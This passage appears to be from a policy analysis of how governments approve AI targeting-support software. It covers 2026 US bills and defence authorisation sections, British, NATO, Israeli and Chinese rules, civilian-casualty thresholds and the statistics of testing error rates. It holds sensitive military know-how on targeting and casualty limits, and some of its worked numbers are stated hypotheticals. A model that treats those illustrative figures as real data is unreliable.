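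1. realistic testing, including against an adversary where feasible
2. a legal and policy review
3. a record of the intended missions, settings and targets, and of known limitations
4. procedures for operators to override the system or turn it off
5. a fallback in case it fails
6. logs good enough for an investigation
7. continuous monitoring after deployment
8. suitable training and doctrine

The bill usefully defines a high-consequence application as a *use* of AI, not as a product. If the Pentagon had approved the warehouse program for counting vehicles, rating buildings as arms stores would be a different use, and the approving official would have a strong reason to demand a new decision. The written record of intended targets would make the change easier to spot.

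The list has weaknesses too. The steps apply only "as appropriate to the application", and the testing must be "sufficient", but no failing result is defined. The bill also requires notice to Congress 15 days before the first deployment of a *category* of application. If the category is target recommendation, a second, much worse program might need no notice.

The proposal from Chris Coons and Jack Reed focuses on autonomous weapons and the AI that supports them. It would require testing throughout a system's life and classify systems by how much human judgement they need to limit risks to life. Mark Kelly's bill would require designers and testers to improve operators' understanding of the system, and would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton separately proposed a study of how AI affects its users' skills.

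Adam Schiff's bill has the most detailed testing rules, according to Just Security. It would require the military to test systems in operational settings with a realistic civilian presence and to examine how people and software work together. It would also require a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, and operators to assess whether the software's outputs comply with the law.

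According to Just Security, the bills don't systematically require an AI-specific assessment of civilian harm before deployment, and they don't address the pace of operations. An officer with half a minute for each of sixty nominations could comply with most of the bills. The Pentagon has had its own policies for reducing civilian harm since 2021, but the bills barely connect with them, and resources for those policies have shrunk drastically since early 2025.

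### Who could waive the rules

Just Security describes exceptions in three of the bills, and they place the decision with quite different people.

Slotkin would let the secretary of defense waive the ban on lethal autonomous weapons in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, provided the system's error rate does not exceed that of trained human operators doing similar work. The other two bans have no such waiver.

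This is the only numerical comparison in the bills, and it is strict enough to rule out some systems. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow. A weapon with that record would fail. But the test does not account for volume. If analysts nominate six buildings a day and software nominates sixty with the same share of mistakes, the software meets the standard and produces ten times as many wrong nominations. The result also depends on which errors the testers count and which cases they use.

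Coons and Reed would exempt some categories of system from the legal and review requirements. One category is weapons that the secretary finds "safer and more reliable" than the alternatives and that stay under continuous human supervision. Congress would have to receive notice and not object. Relying on Congress to object weakens this check, because a busy committee could in effect consent by doing nothing.

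Under Gillibrand's bill, the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon outside the listed exceptions only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the system and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years. Targeting software would need the senior official's written approval, and the bill contains no waiver of that requirement. In extraordinary circumstances, the secretary could delay notifying Congress until 48 hours after deployment, but the software would still have to be approved before it was deployed.

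Of the five, Gillibrand's bill would regulate the warehouse program the most. It names that type of software, ties approval to a particular use and requires a specific official to sign the approval. That official could still approve a program that was wrong about one building in five.

### The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027

Stand-alone bills like these seldom become law, so supporters try to put their proposals into the defence authorisation act, which Congress passes every year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) lists the fiscal 2027 versions as H.R. 8800 in the House and S. 4784 in the Senate.

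The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Section 1647 of the draft would write a policy on autonomous weapons and military AI into permanent law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the section largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, includes substantial parts of Kelly's, and codifies the review in Directive 3000.09. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. The section would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so the committee didn't intend to slow adoption.

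Section 1647's most important change for advisory software is that it would extend the directive's checks from autonomous weapons to an "artificial intelligence capability", according to the text published by the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. Before development, officials would have to verify that the design accounts for risks to "nontargets" and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. American legal reviews have so far covered only weapons. The section would close much of that gap by statute, without any concession on what international law requires.

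Its method of sorting systems by risk is less well designed. An autonomous weapon falls into the higher of two levels if a failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life or safety. An AI capability falls into the higher level if it uses data protected by American privacy laws, or if its failure would "severely affect the ability of the Department to perform the designated mission". A program that mistakes a food store for an arms store would probably qualify because it had failed at its mission of finding arms stores, but the risk to people living nearby wouldn't count separately. Since the section's stated aim includes reducing harm to civilians, this looks like a drafting fault that negotiators could fix with one line.

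Several duties also carry qualifications such as "to the maximum extent practicable" or "when appropriate given system design". The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A cut of that size could leave the office with too few staff to do the required testing.

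Section 1653 of the Senate draft would require regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command. The draft also adopts Slotkin's three prohibitions but drops the waiver, along with its comparison between human and machine error. This makes the ban stricter, but only for autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft doesn't address the directive's existing waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether that waiver would survive.

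Section 1524 of the House bill would instead give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and extend it to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the committee's version listed operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendation. Together, these cover every program used on the warehouse. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change". The revised directive would have to address testing, traceability, human intervention and several other subjects, but the Pentagon would decide what to require under each. This makes the House's requirements vaguer than the Senate's, although its definition of the software is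 better.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills in October, when the full House had passed its version and the Senate's was still the committee draft. Negotiators then produced a compromise, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, which still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 come from the chambers' own bills, and the negotiators may have changed or removed any of them.

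| American rule | Status on 8 December 2026 | Does it reach software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy, with an update ordered | Largely not |
| 2024 memorandum (NSM-25) | Rescinded in June 2026 | It did, for some uses |
| NSPM-11 | In force | Yes, in general terms |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1061 (notice of waivers) | Law | No |
| Fiscal 2026 act, section 1533 (assessment of AI models) | Law, with deadlines in 2027 and 2028 | Yes, mainly systems with 500 or more users |
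| Slotkin, Coons-Reed, Schiff, Gillibrand and Kelly bills | Proposed | Gillibrand's does explicitly |
| Fiscal 2027 bills, Senate section 1647 and House section 1524 | Proposed | Yes |

### The case against new controls

The administration holds that existing law and the military chain of command already provide the necessary restraint. NSPM-11 bases trust in the armed forces on an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" and holds commanders responsible for how they use AI. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that kept good technology from soldiers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

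The law of war applies to a strike whether or not software suggested it, and slow approval can harm civilians if the new system would have spotted a clinic that an older one missed. But the law of war mostly governs the attack, while approval criteria govern the tool. A commander can act in good faith on a score of 0.87 and still destroy a food store, and a court-martial would not improve the program. The argument that a human makes the final decision also holds only if that person notices when the software is wrong, which has to be established by evidence rather than by law.

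A more practical objection is that rules written for today's software may be wrong for later systems. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and former chief information officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in targeting "begs for legislative oversight", but he worried that Congress wouldn't loosen the restrictions in time as the technology improved. A ban justified by a 60 per cent success rate makes little sense once the rate reaches 99 per cent. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset clause, under which detailed rules would lapse after one or two years unless Congress renewed them.

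A sunset clause suits a testing procedure or an error threshold better than a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because that ban doesn't depend on how good the current software is. A sunset clause is also risky because the controls would expire if Congress were deadlocked. So far, American controls on military AI have been more likely to end early than to stay in force too long. The 2024 memorandum lasted less than twenty months, and it was replaced because the president changed, not because anyone had found that casualty forecasts no longer needed testing.

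### Britain, Australia and NATO

Britain comes closest to having a general approval rule. The Ministry of Defence published its directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, known as JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout the ministry, including both weapons and programs that advise analysts. Each main branch of the ministry must have a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks from the start, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

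Britain's JSP 936 avoids the American problem of deciding whether a system that gives advice counts as a weapon. But it doesn't set a single error rate that every system must beat, so it relies on the judgement of whoever assesses the risk. It is also internal policy, which ministers can change without a vote in Parliament. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Britain must also carry out Article 36 reviews.

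In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Australia described its approach as a "system of control". Controls begin with a weapon's design and legal review and continue through training, rules of engagement and targeting to an assessment after its use, so the system doesn't rely on a single approval. People at one stage may therefore catch a failure at another, but only if they don't assume that someone else has already checked. The paper concerned weapons, but most of its controls would suit targeting software equally well.

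NATO's allies agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the mitigation of bias. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to decision support, but they set no minimum level of reliability or explainability, and each ally applies them through its own procedures. They haven't slowed procurement much. In April 2025, NATO announced that it had bought a version of Maven for its operational command six months after setting out the requirement.

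### Israel and China

Israel has no public equivalent of Directive 3000.09 or JSP 936. Its military told the *Guardian* in 2024 that its information systems are merely tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own restrictions. The statement describes a rule for approving individual targets, but not who approved Lavender for use, what error rate they accepted or whether they could have rejected it. Just Security cites reporting that operators often treated Lavender's recommendations as though they were human decisions. If that is accurate, staff didn't reliably follow the verification rule.

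China is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it, but it has published no detailed procedure for approving military AI. Its statements to the Geneva talks give some indication of its policy. In a 2022 paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon has to meet all of these conditions to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it. A program that sends recommendations to an officer would fall well outside the definition. In November 2024 China also agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this doesn't cover conventional uses of targeting software, and China's rules for those are not public.

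## Can a ban on harming civilians be written as a fixed rule?

No national rule now in force forbids software from recommending a strike that would probably kill civilians. Such a rule is easy enough to write, but it would have to be based on a forecast, because nobody can observe the harm before the strike, and forecasts are sometimes badly wrong.

A government has at least four options. It could forbid a system from recommending any action likely to harm civilians, with no exceptions. It could make the ban a default that a named authority may lift on stated grounds. It could also set a casualty threshold or rely on the legal standard of proportionality. The table applies each option to the warehouse, where staff expect that using the small bomb at mid-morning would kill two people in the flats next door.

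| Rule | What it forbids | What staff must measure | Result for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Recommending any action likely to harm civilians | The probability of harm | No strike |
| Default bar | The same, unless a named authority lifts it | The probability of harm, and whether the grounds for lifting the bar hold | No strike until the authority decides |
| Casualty threshold of five | Strikes expected to kill more than five civilians, without higher approval | The expected number of deaths | The local commander may decide |
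| Proportionality | Attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive | The expected harm and the military advantage | Depends on what the warehouse holds |

### A ban with no exceptions

The drafters of an absolute ban, which sounds the simplest of the four, would have to decide whether "harm" covers only deaths or also injuries and damage to homes and the clinic's electricity, and how probable "likely" is. They would also have to define "recommend". The program that ranked the warehouse fourth of sixty only produced a score, so its supplier could argue that it recommended nothing.

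President Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes against terrorism suspects came close to a ban on harming civilians. Utah Public Radio (2016) lists its conditions, which included "near certainty" that the target was present and near certainty that no non-combatant would be injured or killed. The conditions don't define near certainty as a percentage. If officials read it as 95 per cent, they could follow the rule every time and still harm civilians in five of every hundred strikes.

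The guidance applied only outside "areas of active hostilities", and DW's *US drone policy disclosed* notes that the United States counted Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan as such areas. It therefore didn't cover the war against Islamic State, in which the American-led coalition had dropped more than 40,000 bombs by April 2016, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). President Trump's rules replaced it in 2017, as the Nuhanovic Foundation's *2016 US Presidential Policy Guidance redacted version* records. So the strictest American standard governed a fairly small number of planned strikes, for which officials could usually wait. Its use in those strikes is weak evidence that a targeting cell could follow it with sixty nominations to clear by evening.

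A no-strike list is much easier to apply because it requires coordinates rather than a forecast. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches the area around a proposed target. The search always includes the global no-strike list, but the user chooses the radius and any other data. With a radius of 150 metres, the tool would miss the clinic 200 metres from the warehouse. The list can also be out of date, and it never included the farmers' food store, so a building's absence from it proves very little.

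Even a no-strike list isn't quite absolute, because a school or hospital can lose its protection under the law of war if fighters use it for military purposes. Someone therefore needs the power to change an entry.

An absolute ban would also stop much lawful action. A retired officer told Military Times that in September 2014 American commanders had located the seven buildings Islamic State used as its headquarters in Raqqa, but left them standing because civilians lived too close. An absolute ban also counts only the harm a strike would do. If the warehouse held rockets, leaving it alone would endanger civilians on the opposite bank, and the rule would give their deaths no weight.

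### Casualty thresholds

The American thresholds grew out of a cancelled strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found him leaving his house. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who headed the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer stopped the attack because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Central Command then held a conference to agree on numerical limits in advance. With a limit of six, a commander could strike with four possible civilians present without debating the question again.

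By 2011 the limits were formally called non-combatant casualty cut-off values. A strike expected to kill more civilians than the cut-off needed approval from higher up the chain of command. In Iraq in 2003, that approval had to come from the defence secretary or the president, according to Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's former chief of high-value targeting, whose account appears in AlterNet's *Why Do Airstrikes in Afghanistan Keep Killing Exactly 30 People?* (2009). For Gaza, the fullest account is the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), which is based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them anonymous.

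| War | Expected civilian deaths at the usual limit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | AlterNet |
| Iraq, from 2007 | Up to 26 for some targets | Military Times |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | 9 | Military Times |
| Iraq and Syria, against Islamic State | 0 for most targets, later up to 10 in some areas | Defense Daily, Military Times |
| Gaza, before October 2023 | Often 0, sometimes 5, rarely 10 or more | Kingsley |
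| Gaza, from 7 October 2023 | 20 | Kingsley |

(Defense Daily dates the loosening against Islamic State to the end of 2016, but Military Times had already reported it that April.)

The limits also varied with the target. Gersten recalled a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. A limit can therefore include a rough judgement about military advantage, made before the circumstances of a particular strike are known.

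Israeli protocols in Gaza set four levels of risk, which allowed zero, up to five, up to ten or up to twenty civilian deaths. Hours after the Hamas attack of 7 October, an order made the highest level standard and let mid-ranking officers use it even against the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley reports that senior commanders also approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians. From November the military halved the limit for low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. The magazine *+972* had earlier reported a limit of 15 or 20 for each junior operative marked by the Lavender system. Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine's sources were all unnamed and said it couldn't verify their accounts.

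The Israeli military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed, but called the war "hardly comparable" to others and maintained that its methods were lawful. It had earlier told the Guardian that its procedures require it to assess each target individually, that it doesn't make these assessments "categorically", and that it doesn't strike when the expected harm is excessive.

That statement is compatible with a threshold of twenty. An officer who may risk twenty lives still has to decide whether twenty, or two, would be excessive for this target. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends the Israeli thresholds on this ground. It argues that they limit who may approve a strike and are not quotas, and that a strike can be disproportionate below the threshold or lawful above it. It also objects that the Times left out the strikes that commanders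 called off.

This is right about the law, but I am less confident about the psychology. If Gersten's account of 2001 is accurate, Central Command adopted its numbers partly so that commanders could tell lawyers to stand down.

 

Another Israeli order, issued on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Military officials described it to the Times as a cap on the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota. The military removed the limit on 10 October.

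Whatever its wording, a daily total addresses a gap in the per-strike limit, which doesn't restrict the number of strikes. At the maximum of twenty lives per strike, officers would have reached the total of 500 after 25 strikes. Without a total, software that doubles the number of nominations also doubles the harm the rule permits, even if nobody raises the per-strike limit. This matters a great deal for systems that armies buy largely for their speed.

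It is harder to say how many deaths the higher limit caused. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period in its records. But the military was also striking far more targets, giving fewer warnings and using very heavy bombs. Chris Woods, then the group's director, had earlier told Defense Daily that lower thresholds bring better outcomes for civilians. That is plausible, but commanders tend to set low thresholds in less intense campaigns, and the lower intensity could also explain the better outcomes.

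### What waivers do to a default bar

Under a threshold of zero, no strike expected to kill a civilian may go ahead unless someone higher up agrees. Unlike an absolute ban, this rule allows exceptions. It also forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that nothing compels them to do so without cut-off values.

The result then depends on how the authority uses its power. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes needed permission to risk 14 or 15 civilian lives, and had General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, woken at night to ask for it. Gersten said Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to do what he thought best.

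A perfect approval rate has two possible explanations. Gersten may have asked only when the case was overwhelming, which would mean the bar was screening out weaker ones before anyone called, or the call may have become a formality. To tell which, an investigator would need to know how many strikes officers dropped because they didn't want to ask, and whether the approved strikes killed about as many people as forecast.

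Later events suggest that the bar was weakening. From late 2015 the Pentagon let the commander of the war approve riskier strikes himself, because asking Central Command took time and fleeting targets escaped. In 2018 it dropped cut-off values from its doctrine, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it hadn't found them "effective or useful". Something similar seems to have happened in Gaza. Kingsley reports that targets too close to a school or health facility still needed a senior commander's authorisation, and that commanders at that level regularly gave it.

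Frequent waivers may also show that the bar is in the wrong place. If an authority waives it for the same kind of target every week, the government should either change the rule openly or stop granting the waivers. A default bar could force that choice by requiring written grounds each time and suspending the power to waive after, say, ten uses, until someone outside the chain of command has compared the forecasts with the results. Naming the person who may grant a waiver, as some of the 2026 American bills do, isn't enough to force that choice.

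### A thousand nominations

Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, and strikes on 100 of them would harm civilians. Before each strike, an estimator (a person or a program) predicts whether it will harm civilians. The estimator correctly flags 80 of the 100 harmful strikes and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would harm civilians | 80 | 20 | 100 |
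| Would not | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

An absolute ban stops all 170 flagged strikes, more than half of which would have harmed no civilians. The other 830 go ahead, and 20 of them harm civilians. The ban prevents four-fifths of the harmful strikes, a large benefit, but it would be inaccurate to call it a prohibition on harming civilians.

With a default bar, the 170 flagged strikes go to the named authority. If the authority judges nine in ten correctly, it releases 81 of the 90 false alarms and mistakenly releases 8 of the 80 harmful strikes. Compared with the absolute ban, 81 more harmless strikes go ahead, and the total number of harmful strikes rises from 20 to 28. If the authority approves every strike, all 100 harmful ones go ahead and the bar only causes delay. Even a careful authority can't reduce the original 20, because it never reviews those strikes.

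Staff could make the estimator more cautious. It might then flag 95 of the 100 harmful strikes and 300 harmless ones, letting five harmful strikes pass and producing 395 referrals. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a war with China might involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. At 10,000 nominations a day, even the original estimator would refer 1,700. If each review took ten minutes, about twelve officers would need to be on duty at all hours.

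These rates are invented, and the real ones are largely unknown. Garlasco told Defense Daily that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had never seen the Pentagon compare predicted deaths with actual ones. For Iraq in 2003, his own team had used old census figures. The Pentagon replied that it updates its method regularly but that isolating one tool's effect on casualties is generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were necessary because predictions and outcomes differed. Lewis's argument is stronger, because a tool's forecasts can be compared with outcomes at a sample of strike sites even if its effect on the whole war can't be isolated.

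The Gaza estimates show how large the errors can be. According to Kingsley, the Israeli military divided the territory into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of each sector's residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. If half the neighbourhood had left, they would count five people in a building that had ten residents before the war. But families crowd together in war, and if thirty people were sheltering there, the estimate would still be five. The strike would be allowed under a limit of five, even though the true number exceeded the limit of twenty.

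Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model from November 2023. The Israeli military didn't address questions about the model in its reply to the Times. It rarely counted the civilians killed, so its officers had almost no way to check the model. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* argues that this practice broke the duty to take feasible precautions, but it doesn't reject statistics in general. In the Second World War, Allied mathematicians used serial numbers to estimate German tank production at 246 a month, while the conventional intelligence estimate was 1,400. German records later showed that it was 245. A statistical estimate of civilians could also be more accurate than an analyst's guess, provided somebody checks it after the strikes and corrects it.

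Forecasts of civilian deaths are sometimes wrong because nobody has checked who is inside a building. In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed two snipers on a building in Mosul. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the general who approved the strike didn't know the civilians were there. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike if he had known. A stricter rule might not have saved anyone, given what the general knew.

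### When the target itself is wrong

The warehouse case shows a different failure, which counting the neighbours more accurately wouldn't fix. A collateral damage estimate covers only the harm around the target. Once the system has mislabelled the food store as an arms depot, destroying it counts as the purpose of the strike, and the packers inside may count as enemy personnel. If the flats were a kilometre away, the forecast of civilian harm would be zero. An absolute ban, a default bar and a threshold would all allow the strike, because none of them would be triggered.

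Suppose that five of the 20 missed cases among the thousand nominations are mislabelled civilian sites. Those five would still pass even if staff estimated perfectly who lives nearby.

A presumption of civilian status, such as the one in NATO's targeting doctrine, addresses this error directly. While Austin was defence secretary, the Pentagon changed its Law of War Manual to presume that people in combat areas are civilians, according to The Federalist Society's *Refocus Civilian Harm Mitigation on Fighting Enemy War Crimes*. The paper argues that the change compounds the dangers of other policies that restrict American forces more than the law requires.

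The presumption also sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough to rebut it, so an officer in a hurry could decide that a score of 0.87 is enough. Software would need a more definite rule, such as one that no building goes forward as a target on a model's score unless a separate source confirms how the building is used. That rule would block strikes on some real depots, but it would also prompt someone to check the business register.

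### Can proportionality be reduced to numbers?

Proportionality is the only one of the four rules that depends on what a strike would achieve. It gives no figure for "excessive", so a programmer can't turn it into a condition for software to check. It can also permit far more harm than most people would expect. Airwars estimated that the strike on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, killed at least 125 others, and the Cipher Brief article argues that a commander's value may justify a high toll.

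Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that decision-support systems may reduce this judgement to a computation, and treats the casualty cut-off values as an earlier example of the same habit. There are good reasons to worry about this. Civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. The law requires a judgement about the circumstances of one particular attack, whereas a trained model can only relate that attack to patterns in earlier data. A number can also anchor a commander's thinking, so that one who first sees a forecast of twelve casualties may keep thinking in terms of twelve after learning that the flats are full of visiting relatives.

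One reply is that commanders already use numbers. They cannot judge whether the harm to the flats would be excessive without some idea of how many people live there. The French forces' joint doctrine centre likewise calls damage estimates "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014).

The other reply is that a fixed rule needn't measure proportionality. A government may forbid more than the law does, much as a speed limit forbids some driving that would be safe. Deptula objected, correctly, that the zero standard against Islamic State went far beyond what international law requires, but the standard was intended to be stricter than the law.

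Dorsey's argument is therefore convincing against software that labels a strike "proportionate", but much less convincing against a cut-off above which a strike goes to a general. Anchoring is a danger in both cases. A numerical rule should at least state that falling below the number does not mean a strike has passed a legal test.

### Human shields

Critics say strict rules reward an enemy who hides behind civilians. The Federalist Society article argues that focusing on the harm done by American forces encourages enemies to use more human shields, which leads to more civilian deaths in the long run. Deptula told Defense Daily that if expected civilian deaths always made an attack unlawful, fighters would surround themselves with civilians to create a sanctuary, and that many have done so. He also thinks delay leads to more deaths, because Islamic State could go on killing while a target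 in Syria awaited approval, which planners told him in 2015 could take over 45 days.

The objection is strongest against an absolute ban. If the enemy knows that a building can't be struck while a family is inside, it has a strong reason to keep a family there. A default bar gives the enemy less reliable protection, because it can't be sure that the authority will refuse to allow a strike.

But some armed groups want civilians to die. An official told Military Times that Islamic State flew its flags over residential buildings to invite airstrikes and then blame the coalition for the deaths. The Federalist Society article itself says that the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar aimed to increase casualties among Gazans. A permissive rule gives such groups what they want. Civilians forced to act as shields also remain civilians in law, so their deaths still count when a commander judges proportionality.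 The objection is a good reason for a government to choose a default bar over an absolute ban and to keep some of its waiver criteria secret, but it doesn't show that the government should have no bar.

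## Can tests show that a learned system is good enough to approve?

Tests can show that a learned system is good enough for one task in conditions close to those of the test, but not that it is a good targeting system in general. Showing even that much takes far more test cases than most people expect. Nearly all the 2026 American bills rely on testing, yet Just Security finds little in them about what a successful test should demonstrate. The standard could be technical performance, military effectiveness, compliance with the law or the protection of civilians, and a system that does well on one may do badly on another.

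### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

A program that looks for arms depots can flag a food store as a depot (a false positive) or overlook a real depot (a false negative). Both mistakes can lead to civilian deaths, since rockets from an overlooked depot may land in civilian areas, but only a false positive puts a harmless building on the target list.

Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military. The program detects 90 per cent of the military objects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones as military.

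| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Civilian | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. Even a fairly good program can produce this result. Civilian objects outnumber military ones by 99 to 1, so mistakenly flagging even a small share of them can produce more false flags than correct ones.

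The supplier could honestly call this program 95 per cent accurate, because it sorted 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly. A program that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

The base rate is the share of military objects in the survey, here 1 per cent. Test sets often have a much higher base rate, because testers want plenty of confirmed depots. If half of the 10,000 objects were military, the same program would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, so 95 per cent of its flags would be right. A ministry that relied on that result would overestimate the share of correct flags in the field, even though neither error rate had changed. It needs to know both error rates and estimate the base rate where the force will use the program. In a war that estimate is partly a guess, so it makes sense to work out the result for several base rates, including a pessimistic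 one.

The base rate also affects what a score means. A program is calibrated if, among all the buildings that score about 0.87, about 87 per cent are depots. Suppose engineers calibrated the warehouse program on a test set in which half the buildings were depots, and the army then used it in a town where one building in a hundred is a depot. If depots look the same in both places, and so do other buildings, a score of 0.87 in the town means a probability of about 6 per cent. (The score corresponds to odds of about 6.7 to 1, which have to be divided by 99 because the town has 99 other buildings for every depot.) The commander who approved the warehouse strike could not tell from the score alone which probability applied.

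### How many cases a test needs

Testers who run a program on a number of cases and see no errors can't conclude that it never makes any. A program with a true error rate of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake. Its chance of a clean run is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of cases, and that chance first drops below 5 per cent at 299 cases.

A program with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would get through about 300 independent test cases without an error less than one time in twenty. An error-free test of that length therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, an error rate below 1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 error-free cases. As a rule of thumb, testers can find the number of cases they need by dividing three by the error rate they want to rule out. If the program makes one error, the 1 per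 cent claim requires about 475 cases instead of 300.

A system with a low error rate can still produce many wrong nominations if it handles enough targets. In a sworn declaration in June 2026, quoted by Just Security, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer described strikes on 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours of the Iran war, with Maven and a version of the chatbot Grok contributing to the work. If 1 per cent of those targets were wrong, that would be 20 mistaken targets in four days. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. At the higher rate, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would produce five wrong nominations a day.

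The lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues from this that even a confirmed low error rate would leave thousands of civilians at risk. The arithmetic is right, but it also applies to human analysts, so it is a stronger argument against very large target lists than against software itself.

Comparing two error rates takes much more testing than putting a ceiling on one. Take a program that is wrong 4 per cent of the time and another that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 cases, luck alone will typically put the better program somewhere between 28 and 52 errors and the worse one between 37 and 63. The ranges overlap so much that the worse program could easily win. The standard formula for the number of cases needed in each group is

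n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For 4 and 5 per cent it gives roughly 6,700 cases for each program. The factor of 7.85 builds in a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist and an 80 per cent chance, called the power of the test, of detecting one that does. Big differences are much easier to find. About 50 cases in each group would be enough to tell a 60 per cent success rate from an 84 per cent one.

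All these numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and military test cases often aren't. Thirty pictures of the same warehouse are closer to one case than to thirty, because whatever causes an error in one picture will probably cause one in the next. Suppose testers have 3,000 images of 100 sites, 30 of each. If the errors at a site have a correlation of 0.5, the images carry about as much information as 194 independent cases, but the test report would list 3,000.

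### No worse than which humans?

Few ministries could collect thousands of confirmed depots, so a ministry might ask only that software do no worse than people. The waiver in Slotkin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), already sets this test for autonomous weapons. It compares the probability of "a result inconsistent with commander intent" with the "documented error rate" of trained operators under "equivalent conditions". A ministry could easily use the same test for the warehouse program.

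It would first have to find the analysts' documented error rate, which exists only if someone recorded what analysts concluded about many buildings and then found out what the buildings contained. Garlasco says the Pentagon has seldom compared its casualty forecasts with the results. If he is right, its records of analysts' other errors may be no better.

Then it would have to choose which humans to compare the program with. A rested specialist with an hour for each building will make fewer mistakes than a tired generalist with two minutes, and the choice between them could decide whether the program passes. Requiring "equivalent conditions" could also put the analysts at a disadvantage. If they see only the drone footage that the program sees, they can't check the business register, which is the sort of thing people do better. The fairest comparison is with the whole process that the software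 would replace, including any vetting.

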